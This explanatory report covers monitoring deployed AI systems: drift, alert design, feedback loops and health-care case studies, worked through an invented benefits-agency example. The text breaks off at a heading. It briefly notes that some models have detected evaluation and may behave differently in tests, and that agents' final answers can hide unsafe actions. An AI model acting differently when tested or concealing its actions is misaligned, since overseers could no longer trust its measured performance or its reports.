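# Overseeing AI systems after deployment: why performance declines and why monitoring misses unanticipated failures

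## What it means to oversee an AI system in use

Overseeing an AI system in use means checking that it still does its job on real cases, and correcting or stopping it when it does not. Oversight starts at deployment, when an organization begins using the system on actual loan applications, X-rays or benefit claims. A system that passed its tests can perform worse later because the people it serves, the data it receives, the rules it applies or the software around it change. Organizations try to detect this decline with monitors, which regularly record a quantity and raise an alert when it moves too far from its usual level. A monitor covers only what somebody decided to record, so an unanticipated failure can continue for a long time without an alert.

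### The model and the system around it

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, or parameters, a computer has adjusted to fit example data. Given the details of a benefit claim, for example, it returns a number. It does not collect those details, decide how high a number calls for action, or write to the claimant. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to distinguish models from systems. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the calculation), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

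It is less clear whether the staff are part of the system. Most official definitions are based on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which in 2019 described an AI system as sensors, operational logic and actuators (the parts that act on the world). Sun and colleagues point out that a program that only calculates a credit score has no actuator, so on a strict reading it is not an AI system. The bank employee who grants or refuses the loan acts as the actuator, and the OECD's diagram allows for human sensors and actuators. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, explicitly includes the people who operate the system and act on its outputs in its definition.

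For oversight, it is more useful to define an AI system broadly, as a model together with the data feeds, software, staff and procedures that turn its outputs into decisions. Decisions can get worse even when the model itself has not changed. For example, a data supplier might start sending monthly instead of annual income, or caseworkers under pressure might stop reading the files and accept whatever the model suggests.

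Existing monitoring is narrower than this. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the outputs, and found that monitoring concentrates on the layer where the model turns a prepared input into an output. None of their sources covered all five layers. One layer exists only in systems built around AI agents, so not every source could be expected to cover all five, but only eight covered four.

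The boundary between a model and the system built around it can also determine who is held responsible for a fault. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components added around the model had elicited the behavior.

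### Testing before deployment and monitoring after it

Before deployment, a team tests a model on cases with known answers, so it can count the model's mistakes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this is not enough. Most tests take place under controlled conditions that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The last two problems mainly concern generative AI, which produces text or images. A simple model that scores claims will usually give the same claim the same score, but its test conditions can still differ from its working conditions.

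Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial operation. They define monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, including evaluation and data collection. These definitions are broad enough that a pilot in a single office counts as deployment, and a yearly manual check of paper files counts as monitoring. The definition of monitoring excludes studies of the wider AI economy, such as adoption figures. It also covers only measurement, whereas oversight has to include acting on the results.

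The largest practical difference between testing an AI system and monitoring it is whether outcome labels are available. An outcome label is the correct answer for a case, learned after the system has given its output. A test set includes all its labels, but in use they are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable," according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. Ordinary software monitoring tracks things like response times and error messages, so it can reveal a crashed server within minutes but not a wrong risk score, which looks the same as a right one.

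Surveys suggest that such problems are common. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 70% had encountered problems in production systems, including declining model performance. They recruited respondents through social media and a paid survey platform, and about half had three years' experience or less, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate in any particular kind of organization. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which they cite, found that most models in production are not monitored.

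### An example: the benefits agency

In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 10% contain an error, such as a misstated income. Its model flags some claims, which caseworkers then check, and the agency pays the rest without further review. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which gives the following result each month.

| | Claims with an error | Claims without an error | Total |
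|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problem cases that the system flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,100 out of 9,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true problem cases, here 800 out of 1,700, or 47%. Caseworkers therefore find nothing wrong in more than half of the claims they open. Precision is much lower than the other two figures because sound claims outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the sound claims produces 900 false flags, more than the 800 correct ones.

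Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right. The agency's model gets 800 plus 8,100 claims right, or 89%. This commonly quoted figure is nearly useless here, because a model that flagged nothing would be right about all 9,000 sound claims and score 90% without catching any errors.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The agency's model gives each claim a probability of containing an error and flags those above a cut-off. If it is well calibrated, about 20% of the claims it gives a 20% probability contain an error. Calibration can fail while the flags stay the same. If a fault halved every probability and the agency halved the cut-off to match, caseworkers would receive the same 1,700 claims, but adding up the probabilities to forecast the month's errors would give 500 instead of 1,000.

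The agency can fill in the whole table only during testing. Once the model is in use, caseworkers find out which of the 1,700 claims they review contain errors, which is enough to calculate precision. The 200 missed errors are among the 8,300 claims that nobody reviews. Unless the agency also checks some of those, it cannot work out sensitivity, specificity or accuracy.

### The four pieces of a monitor

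The people who set up a monitor choose its four parts: a recorded quantity, a baseline to compare it with, a threshold for raising an alert, and a person or process that responds. The agency might record precision every month, use the 47% measured in the first months as the baseline, and set the alert threshold three percentage points lower. After an alert, the head of the claims unit would have a week to examine a sample of recent flags and decide whether to suspend the model.

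Suppose the agency had recorded the number of flags, which is easier to measure. If the model still flagged 1,700 claims but only 600 of them contained an error, precision would fall to 35% and missed errors would double to 400. The number of flags would stay the same, so there would be no alert.

The choice of baseline matters as much. If precision falls by one point a month, ignoring chance variation, a comparison with launch reaches the three-point threshold in the third month, but a comparison with the previous month never reaches it, however far precision falls. A baseline from the test data can also mislead, because developers sometimes test on equal numbers of faulty and sound cases. On such a set, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a precision of 89%. If the agency used that figure as its baseline, it would get an alert in the first month even though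 nothing was wrong.

When the agency sets the alert threshold, it trades false alerts against missed declines. With 1,700 flags a month, precision typically varies by about 1.2 points in either direction by chance. An alert set one point below the baseline would go off by chance in roughly one month out of five. An alert set three points below would do so less than once in ten years, but it could easily miss a real and lasting loss of two points. Practitioners surveyed by Naveed and colleagues said that alert thresholds are hard to set and that monitoring causes alert fatigue, in which staff have seen so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously.

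Someone must then act on what monitoring finds, because without a plan for responding, monitoring does little more than record the decline. In their 2026 literature review, Naveed and colleagues count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change, so sending an alert does not qualify. They found far more material on detecting and reporting problems than on explaining or correcting them. One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

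According to the same review, people mostly select the quantities by hand, but software often helps set the baselines and thresholds. For example, a program may recalculate the baseline from the last 90 days. A person still chose that moving window, which makes slow decline harder to see. Little evidence exists to guide such decisions. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation of it, and only nine report testing it in live production.

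### NIST's six categories of monitoring

Precision is one of many quantities an agency could record. Rao and colleagues sort these quantities into six categories. Each entry below paraphrases one of their questions and applies it to the fictional agency.

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? The agency tracks the share of flags that caseworkers confirm.
- Operational: does the service run consistently across its infrastructure? The agency checks that every claim gets a score before its payment date.
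- Human factors: is the system transparent to the people who work with it, and are its outputs of high quality? The agency asks whether caseworkers understand why a claim has a flag.
- Security: is the system secure against attack and misuse? The agency looks for claimants who have learned which wording avoids a flag.
- Compliance: does the system adhere to the relevant laws and directives? The agency confirms that claimants receive the notices that the law requires.
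- Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing? The agency studies whether delayed payments push families into debt.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where most of the authors worked, built the categories from papers and workshops. It began with 23 papers and a draft list, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first was for 33 experts from federal agencies, another was for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and another was for 157 participants through the NIST AI Consortium. (The report puts total attendance at more than 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

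The paper organizes what practitioners and researchers say about monitoring, including its cost and the shortage of expertise, but does not measure how well any monitor works. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes. The paper focuses on generative AI but considers its concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning, which would include a model that flags claims. Under functionality, the category closest to the agency's precision monitor, it lists setting baselines and thresholds as an open gap. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and the paper suggests that researchers may have neglected the subject.

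## Why a system that worked at launch gets worse

The performance of an AI system depends on the cases it receives, the right answers to them and the way the system turns each case into a decision. All of these can change after launch. Statisticians describe the cases and their answers with a joint distribution, written P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of an input x and an outcome y. For the fictional benefits agency, x stands for the details of a claim and y for whether the claim contains an error. If s(x) is the system's decision on a claim and L is the cost of that decision when the outcome is y, then

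average cost per case = the sum, over all x and y, of P(x, y) × L(s(x), y).

The system's average loss rises when P(x, y) shifts towards cases that the system handles badly. It can also rise when somebody alters part of the system, which changes s. In some settings, people act on the system's decisions, which changes P(x, y).

### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in the right answers to them, so any change in P(x, y) counts. The rules of probability allow the joint distribution to be split in two ways:

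- P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)
- P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how common each kind of claim is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a claim with those details contains an error. P(y) is the overall error rate, and P(x|y) describes what faulty claims and sound claims look like. Each of the main kinds of drift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
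- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes and, in the pure case, P(x) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed similar definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) because researchers were using the same names for different things. They call label shift "prior probability shift". Researchers still don't agree on the names. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that research on data streams commonly uses "concept drift" for any change.

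Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the definitions to cause and effect. They expect label shift where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. If flu becomes more common, patients with flu still have the same symptoms, so P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. They expect covariate shift where the inputs determine the outcome, and give card fraud as an example. Benefit errors fit neither description neatly because causation can run in either direction. A second job can lead a claimant to misstate their income, while a claimant who hides a partner leaves traces in the claim.

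New applicants are a typical source of covariate shift. Suppose 8,000 of the agency's monthly claims come from employees and 2,000 from self-employed people, and each group accounts for 500 of the 1,000 errors. The model catches 450 of the employees' errors but only 350 of the self-employed group's, because irregular incomes make errors harder to spot. A recession then brings in another 2,000 claims a month from self-employed people who resemble the existing ones. Errors rise to 1,500, of which the model catches 1,150. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 77% and missed errors rise from 200 to 350, although the model performs as well as before on each group's claims. The overall error rate also rises, from 10% to 12.5%, so a change in the error rate does not prove label shift has occurred.

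A changed eligibility rule causes concept drift. Suppose a new law requires claimants to report savings they could previously leave out, which makes 500 of the 9,000 sound claims faulty. The forms look the same, so the model still flags 1,700 claims. If it flags a tenth of the newly faulty claims, as it does for sound claims in general, it now catches 850 of 1,500 errors. Sensitivity drops from 80% to 57%, but precision rises from 47% to 50% because 50 of the old false flags are now correct. An agency that watched only precision and the number of flags would conclude that the model had improved slightly.

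In a well-known case from medicine, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 2016. Doctors then gave the label to different people, although the patients themselves had not changed. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, reports that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

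Administrative labels can change in the same way. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions says in its statistical release *Fraud and error in the benefit system* that it assumes fraud when a claimant does not supply requested evidence and the claim ends. It reviews these cases after four months and has changed the adjustment it makes for them. A model trained on labels assigned before such a change would predict a slightly different outcome from the one the department now counts.

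Several kinds of drift can occur at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of UK benefit spending lost to fraud and error rose by a record amount, to 4.3%. According to The Straits Times' *Welfare fraud costs Britain $17 billion as Burnham vows crackdown*, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's budget watchdog, attributed most of the surge to universal credit, the main working-age benefit, and chiefly to a "Covid-19 cohort" of claimants. It also cited a greater willingness to commit fraud and said that easier claiming rules might have contributed. New claimants change P(x), while a greater willingness to commit fraud makes an error more likely for the same details on the form, which changes P(y|x). The pandemic suggests that a benefits agency cannot count on such combinations being rare, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought they were. They also called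 the combinations impossible to solve at the time.

### When errors become less common

Label shift can make a system look both worse and better. Suppose the agency's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the model's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%. The monthly figures then change as follows:

| | Error rate 10% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 1,000 | 500 |
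| Errors flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 100 |
| Sound claims flagged | 900 | 950 |
| Total flags | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| Precision | 47% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.5% |

With an error rate of p, the two percentages at the bottom come from these formulas:

- precision = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))
- accuracy = 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.1p

Precision falls because there are fewer errors to find and slightly more sound claims to flag by mistake. Accuracy rises because the model is better at clearing sound claims than at catching faulty ones, and sound claims now make up more of the total. Caseworkers used to open about two claims to find one error, and now they open more than three. Whether the system has become worse depends on what the agency wants from it. It lets through half as many errors as before, but caseworkers find fewer errors per hour of review.

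The model's probabilities also become wrong. The odds that a claim contains an error are the product of two ratios:

odds of an error = P(x|error) / P(x|no error) × p / (1 − p)

Label shift doesn't change the first ratio. The second falls from 1/9 to 1/19, so every claim's odds of containing an error are multiplied by about 0.47. A claim that the model scores at 50% now has a 32% chance of containing an error, and one scored at 20% has an 11% chance. P(y|x) therefore changes under label shift too, as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. Label shift keeps the claims in the same order of risk because it multiplies all their odds by the same number, but concept drift can change the order.

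The UK has had a fall of roughly this size. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) put universal credit overpayments at 8.5%, down from a record 14.7% four years earlier. These are shares of spending, not of claims with an error (DWP, *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, 2026). If the share of claims with an error had fallen by the same amount, the precision of the fictional agency's model would have dropped from 58% to 43%.

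But label shift requires faulty claims to look the same throughout, and they probably did not. The OBR put wrongful inactivity claims within universal credit, which include some health-related benefits, at £3.9 billion in 2025, up £2.3 billion from 2019–20. Over the same period, the overall rate of fraud and error returned to about its earlier level. The mix of errors had evidently changed, and a model trained on the old mix might miss more errors in the new one.

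Before outcomes are known, an agency may be unable to tell which kind of drift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The fall from 1,700 flags to 1,350 could mean that claimants make fewer errors (label shift), in which case a claim scored at 50% now has a 32% chance of containing an error. It could also mean that many self-employed claimants have left (covariate shift), in which case the chance is still 50%.

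### Changes inside the system

The data can also change when nothing has happened to the claimants. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "natural" drift, caused by outside influences such as markets and user behavior, from "unnatural" drift, caused by faults such as broken data pipelines, the chains of programs that collect, convert and deliver a model's inputs.

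In their example, a sudden drop in a shop's recorded page visits by younger customers triggers an alert on a model that predicts who will stop buying. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone might have changed the data format without telling the team, which calls for a repair. The statistical alert is the same in all three cases, so the engineers have to check error logs and marketing calendars to find the cause.

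Changes in units and codes cause many of the simplest faults. When a supplier switches from annual to monthly income, a claimant who earns £24,000 a year appears in the data with an income of £2,000. The model processes that number correctly and returns the score of a very poor household. Or suppose the agency adds a box for "separated" to its form, but the conversion program doesn't recognize the new code. If the program treats the answer as missing and fills the gap with the most common one, it will record every separated claimant as "single". Retraining on such data would build the fault into the model, which would then go wrong again once someone repaired the feed.

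Predictions can also become less accurate because the data behind them is old. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, studied a score that estimates each Scottish resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. When they left the model unchanged but gave it fresh patient records, its performance did not decline significantly over about three years. Scores that they calculated once and then reused gradually became less accurate, because the patients' health had changed. A data feed that stops updating has the same effect.

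Some inputs record what staff do, and these change when staff are told to work differently. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders for a lactate blood test. Doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis, so the order predicts the disease. If a hospital adopts a policy of testing more patients, the order becomes a weaker predictor. In an invented example, 40 of 100 tested patients have sepsis under the old practice and 60 of 400 under the new one, so the chance that a tested patient has sepsis drops from 40% to 15%. According to *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, updated medical devices and new guidelines can also shift the data.

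A system can also get worse without any change to the model if staff change how they use its output. If the agency's caseworkers start to trust the flags and uphold a fifth of the 900 false ones, 180 claimants a month get a wrong decision. The agency's records then contain 980 confirmed errors among 1,700 flags, so measured precision rises from 47% to 58% while the quality of decisions falls. The system also gets worse if caseworkers start to ignore flags.

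Agencies have less control over a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The provider can replace the model without changing its name, or withdraw a version and force customers to switch. A newer version may do better in general tests but still disrupt a system that a team adjusted to the old one. Suppose the agency's scores come from such a model, and an update raises sensitivity to 85% but lowers specificity to 85%. At the old cut-off, the system flags 850 faulty claims and 1,350 sound ones, 2,200 in all, and precision falls to 39%. The new version may rank claims as well as the old one but give them higher probabilities. If caseworkers can open only 1,700 files a month, 500 claimants join a queue every month until someone raises the cut-off.

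The format of the answers can change too. If the old version replied "yes" or "no" and the new one replies in a sentence, a program that looks for the single word "yes" may stop flagging claims. When the provider retires the old version, the agency has to find such problems before the shutdown date, because it cannot switch back afterwards.

Systems built on language models, which generate text, have more parts that can change. One is the prompt, the instructions sent to the model along with the user's question. If someone adds "answer briefly" to the prompt of a system that advises people on benefits, its answers may start to omit exceptions and deadlines. Many such systems also use retrieval, searching a store of documents and adding the passages they find to the prompt. If the agency uploads this year's guidance without removing last year's, the system may quote an expired income limit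 even though the model hasn't changed. Naveed and colleagues recommend assessing retrieval separately from the writing of the answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a poor answer came from a missing document, an irrelevant one or the model's misuse of a good one.

AI agents carry out several steps with outside tools, such as a database search or a payment calculator. When a tool's owner renames a field, the agent's requests may start to fail. According to Naveed and colleagues, the agent's final response may not show repeated loops, invalid requests or half-finished tasks. They add that even a correct answer may have come from an unsafe action.

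### When decisions change the outcomes

A hospital model that predicts which patients will deteriorate is useful only if doctors act on its predictions, but doing so changes the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the 400 cases. The records then contain 200 deteriorations among the 1,000 flagged patients, so measured precision is 20%, although the true precision is still 40%. If treatment had prevented every case, measured precision would be zero. Measured sensitivity can fall too. If 100 unflagged patients deteriorate, preventing those 200 cases lowers it from 80% (400 of 500) to 67% (200 of 300).

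Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a prognostic model can appear less accurate when doctors successfully act on its predictions. In their example, a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and doctors respond with fluids and steroids. If the treatment works, the model appears to overestimate risk, and doctors may lose trust in it.

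In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect with a published model based on hospital records. They changed the records of some untreated flagged patients to "treated", then changed the outcome to "did not deteriorate" for some of those who had deteriorated. The model's measured performance fell steeply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions stayed the same. In another simulation, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points made measured sensitivity about 40% lower than its true value and measured precision about 65% lower than its true value.

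They also derive a correction. If D is deterioration and A is an alert, then

true precision = P(D|A) − CE / P(A),

where CE is the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model causes. In the example above, for every 1,000 flagged patients the model prevents 200 deteriorations, so CE / P(A) is −0.2 and true precision is 0.2 + 0.2, or 40%. The arithmetic is easy, but the hospital has to know how many deteriorations the treatment prevented. It can estimate this by comparing treated and untreated patients, provided that no unrecorded difference between them affects the result, and no test can confirm that. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would avoid the problem but might put those patients at risk. The correction has so far worked in simulations, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

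A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patients die. When the team retrains the model on these records, it predicts 0%. Better machines might meanwhile have saved some of these patients, but the hospital would never find out because it no longer gives ECMO to anyone in the group.

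van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its discrimination, its ability to separate people with different outcomes, stays the same or improves. In their hypothetical case, a cancer center used to give radiotherapy to everyone and now reserves it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. With invented figures, six-month survival might remain at 70% in the slow-growing group and fall from 40% to 20% in the fast-growing group. The gap widens from 30 points to 50, so the model separates the groups better than ever, and patients die because of it.

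Whether a change in discrimination is good or bad therefore depends on what doctors did before deployment. Under the assumptions of the proof, if doctors previously treated no one and now use the model to direct treatment to high-risk patients, a fall in discrimination means that the model is helping. If they previously treated everyone, the same fall means that it is doing harm. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a stable mix of patients, so a hospital cannot apply it as a rule, but it does show that falling accuracy is not always a bad sign. The paper also shows that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because acting on it has changed no one's outcome.

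*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the general theory of such feedback. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Ordinary machine-learning theory treats the distribution of cases as fixed. Performative prediction replaces this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The relevant measure of performance is then Risk(θ, D(θ)), the model's average error on the data that its use produces.

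Retraining is the usual response to drift. When a model's predictions influence the data it is retrained on, repeated retraining settles on a single model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best parameters, and β measures how strongly the slope of the error depends on the data. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, three rounds leave at most an eighth of the original distance. If this theorem's conditions don't hold, retraining may never settle.

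When doctors use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat, retraining can fail to make the model accurate. Suppose they treat patients whose predicted risk of deteriorating is 30% or more. In one group, 40% deteriorate without treatment and 20% with it. A model trained on untreated patients predicts 40%, so doctors treat the group and the recorded rate falls to 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating the group and the rate returns to 40%. No prediction for this group can be correct, because any prediction of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20% and any lower prediction leads to 40%. Economists showed in the 1950s that a correct prediction always exists if outcomes respond continuously to predictions, but here the outcome jumps at the treatment threshold.

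Even when retraining settles on one model, that model may be poor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. The 0% forecast for transplant patients fits this definition because it is perfectly accurate as long as doctors follow it, and the hospital's records contain no evidence against it.

Public Health Scotland used version 3 of its emergency-admission score for about ten years without changing its coefficients, and family doctors could see the scores and intervene. If they kept a certain kind of patient out of the hospital, such patients would appear to be at low risk in the records used to train version 4. Doctors who switched to version 4 might then withdraw the help that had prevented those admissions. To avoid this, Liley and colleagues suggest giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which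 slightly reduces discrimination and calibration. They do not measure how many patients version 3 had actually kept out of the hospital, so the size of the danger is unknown. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raises the same concern about clinical models generally, that updates based on altered outcomes could remove useful signals.

The same may be happening in benefits. The government's written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) credited the fall in fraud and error from 4.3% to 3.2% partly to prevention and the use of data and analytics. This is a minister's explanation, not a trial result. But if checks do deter false claims, they lower the error rate from the level in the model's training data. The drop in precision from 47% to 30% in the agency's table could then be a sign that its checks were working. Claimants may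 also learn which answers avoid a flag, in which case errors continue undetected by the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats such attempts to change an outcome by altering the inputs as part of the same subject.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Rule changes, new data formats and provider updates usually take effect on a particular day, so performance drops at once and the date often points to the cause. The pandemic was also sudden, though not tied to a single day. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) gives a comparable overpayment rate of 3.1% for 2019–20, and describes a substantial rise during the pandemic and a general decline after it. DWP publishes the estimate only once a year, so a jump within a few weeks would look the same as a steady rise over twelve months.

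The later decline, from 4.3% to 3.2% over four years, was gradual, as are many changes in medicine, such as aging populations and improving treatments. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated. The Scottish result is a counterexample, since a model can keep working through several years of change if the relationships it relies on hold steady. Gradual drift is harder to trace than a sudden drop because no single event marks its start and several small causes may add up.

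Seasonal changes reverse on their own. If temporary Christmas jobs raise the agency's error rate to 15% every December, precision climbs to 59% that month and returns to 47% in January, with no change in the model's ability to tell faulty claims from sound ones. Comparing January with December would show a loss of nearly 12 points, but comparing it with the previous January would show none. A model retrained on December's claims would overestimate the risk of error for the rest of the year.

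## How much accuracy deployed systems lose, and how fast

Most published measurements of decline come from health care, where records show within months whether a patient died or went to the hospital. The size of the decline depends heavily on which metric researchers use. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one cancer model's sensitivity fell by 16.5 percentage points, but its ability to rank patients by risk changed little. A risk score for US veterans lost more than a fifth of its precision, while its accuracy stayed at about 90%.

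### Different measures of the same decline

The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses a model to estimate the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. If the estimated risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the doctor to discuss the patient's wishes for treatment and end-of-life care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. The model's sensitivity fell from 58.8% before the pandemic to 42.3% in June to December 2020.

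Overall mortality was similar in the two periods, so it does not explain the drop. The model relies on blood tests, and patients were having fewer of them. The share of appointments with no recent laboratory results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The model gave those appointments an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. Some patients without tests were probably healthier, and the study could not rule out other unrecorded differences between the periods.

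News reports give a smaller figure. *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a KFF Health News article in Scientific American, reported that the model got 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The closest match in the preprint is the share of appointments the model flagged as high-risk, which fell 6.8 points, from 35.0% to 28.2%. If the figure came from there, it measures how often the model flagged appointments. Sensitivity fell by more than twice as much.

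Even the loss in sensitivity depends on which appointments the researchers counted. The main result uses each patient's first appointment in each period. When Parikh and colleagues picked an appointment at random instead, sensitivity fell 11.7 points, from 71.5% to 59.8%. The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. If the model still ranked patients about as well as before, a lower cut-off could have caught some of the missed patients, but it would also have produced more false flags.

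Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt the discussion with patients who needed it. Some of them might otherwise have avoided unnecessary chemotherapy. His estimate goes beyond the study, which compared predictions with deaths and did not track the discussions. Doctors can also start the discussion without a prompt.

The largest public-sector study concerns the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US veterans. Its Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than 5 million people by their risk of hospitalization or death in the next 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines one score per veteran from each December. The VA trained this version on 2016 data and deployed it in January 2019, so the researchers applied it retrospectively to the earlier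 years. The table shows the results when the score flags the riskiest tenth of veterans, with some percentages calculated from the paper's published counts.

| Scores from December | Hospitalized or died within 90 days | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

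Precision fell by 4 points, and Kolla and colleagues estimate that this period added 18,288 false positives. But the model found about the same share of the veterans who went on to be hospitalized or die. Because it always flags a tenth of veterans, its precision follows from two other numbers:

precision = sensitivity × outcome rate / 0.10

If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level of 48.4% while the outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, precision would have dropped to 14.4%. Nearly all of the loss therefore reflects a rarer outcome, as in the benefits agency's label-shift example. Consistent with this explanation, removing the inputs that had shifted or carried the most weight and retraining the model did not reduce the decline.

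Kolla and colleagues associate the drift mainly with the pandemic, but the largest one-year drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came with the scores from December 2019. Most of the following 90 days had passed before US states began issuing stay-at-home orders in March 2020, so something else probably lowered the recorded outcome rate that winter. Neither of the paper's two shorter comparisons, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, includes this drop.

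The decline also affected a quality measure. Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which focuses on comfort and quality of life in serious illness. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among those who received a visit rose from 61% to 69%. The measure no longer described the same kind of patient, although some of the false positives may still have needed the visit, since a serious illness can last much longer than 90 days.

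The choice of cut-off helps explain why sensitivity fell at Penn but held steady at the VA. Penn's cut-off is a fixed risk of 10%, so when scores drop, the model flags fewer people. The VA's cut-off is a rank, so a general drop in scores leaves the number of flags unchanged. An agency that flags a fixed share of its cases should expect a change in the error rate to show up mainly in precision.

### Predicted risks tend to go wrong before rankings do

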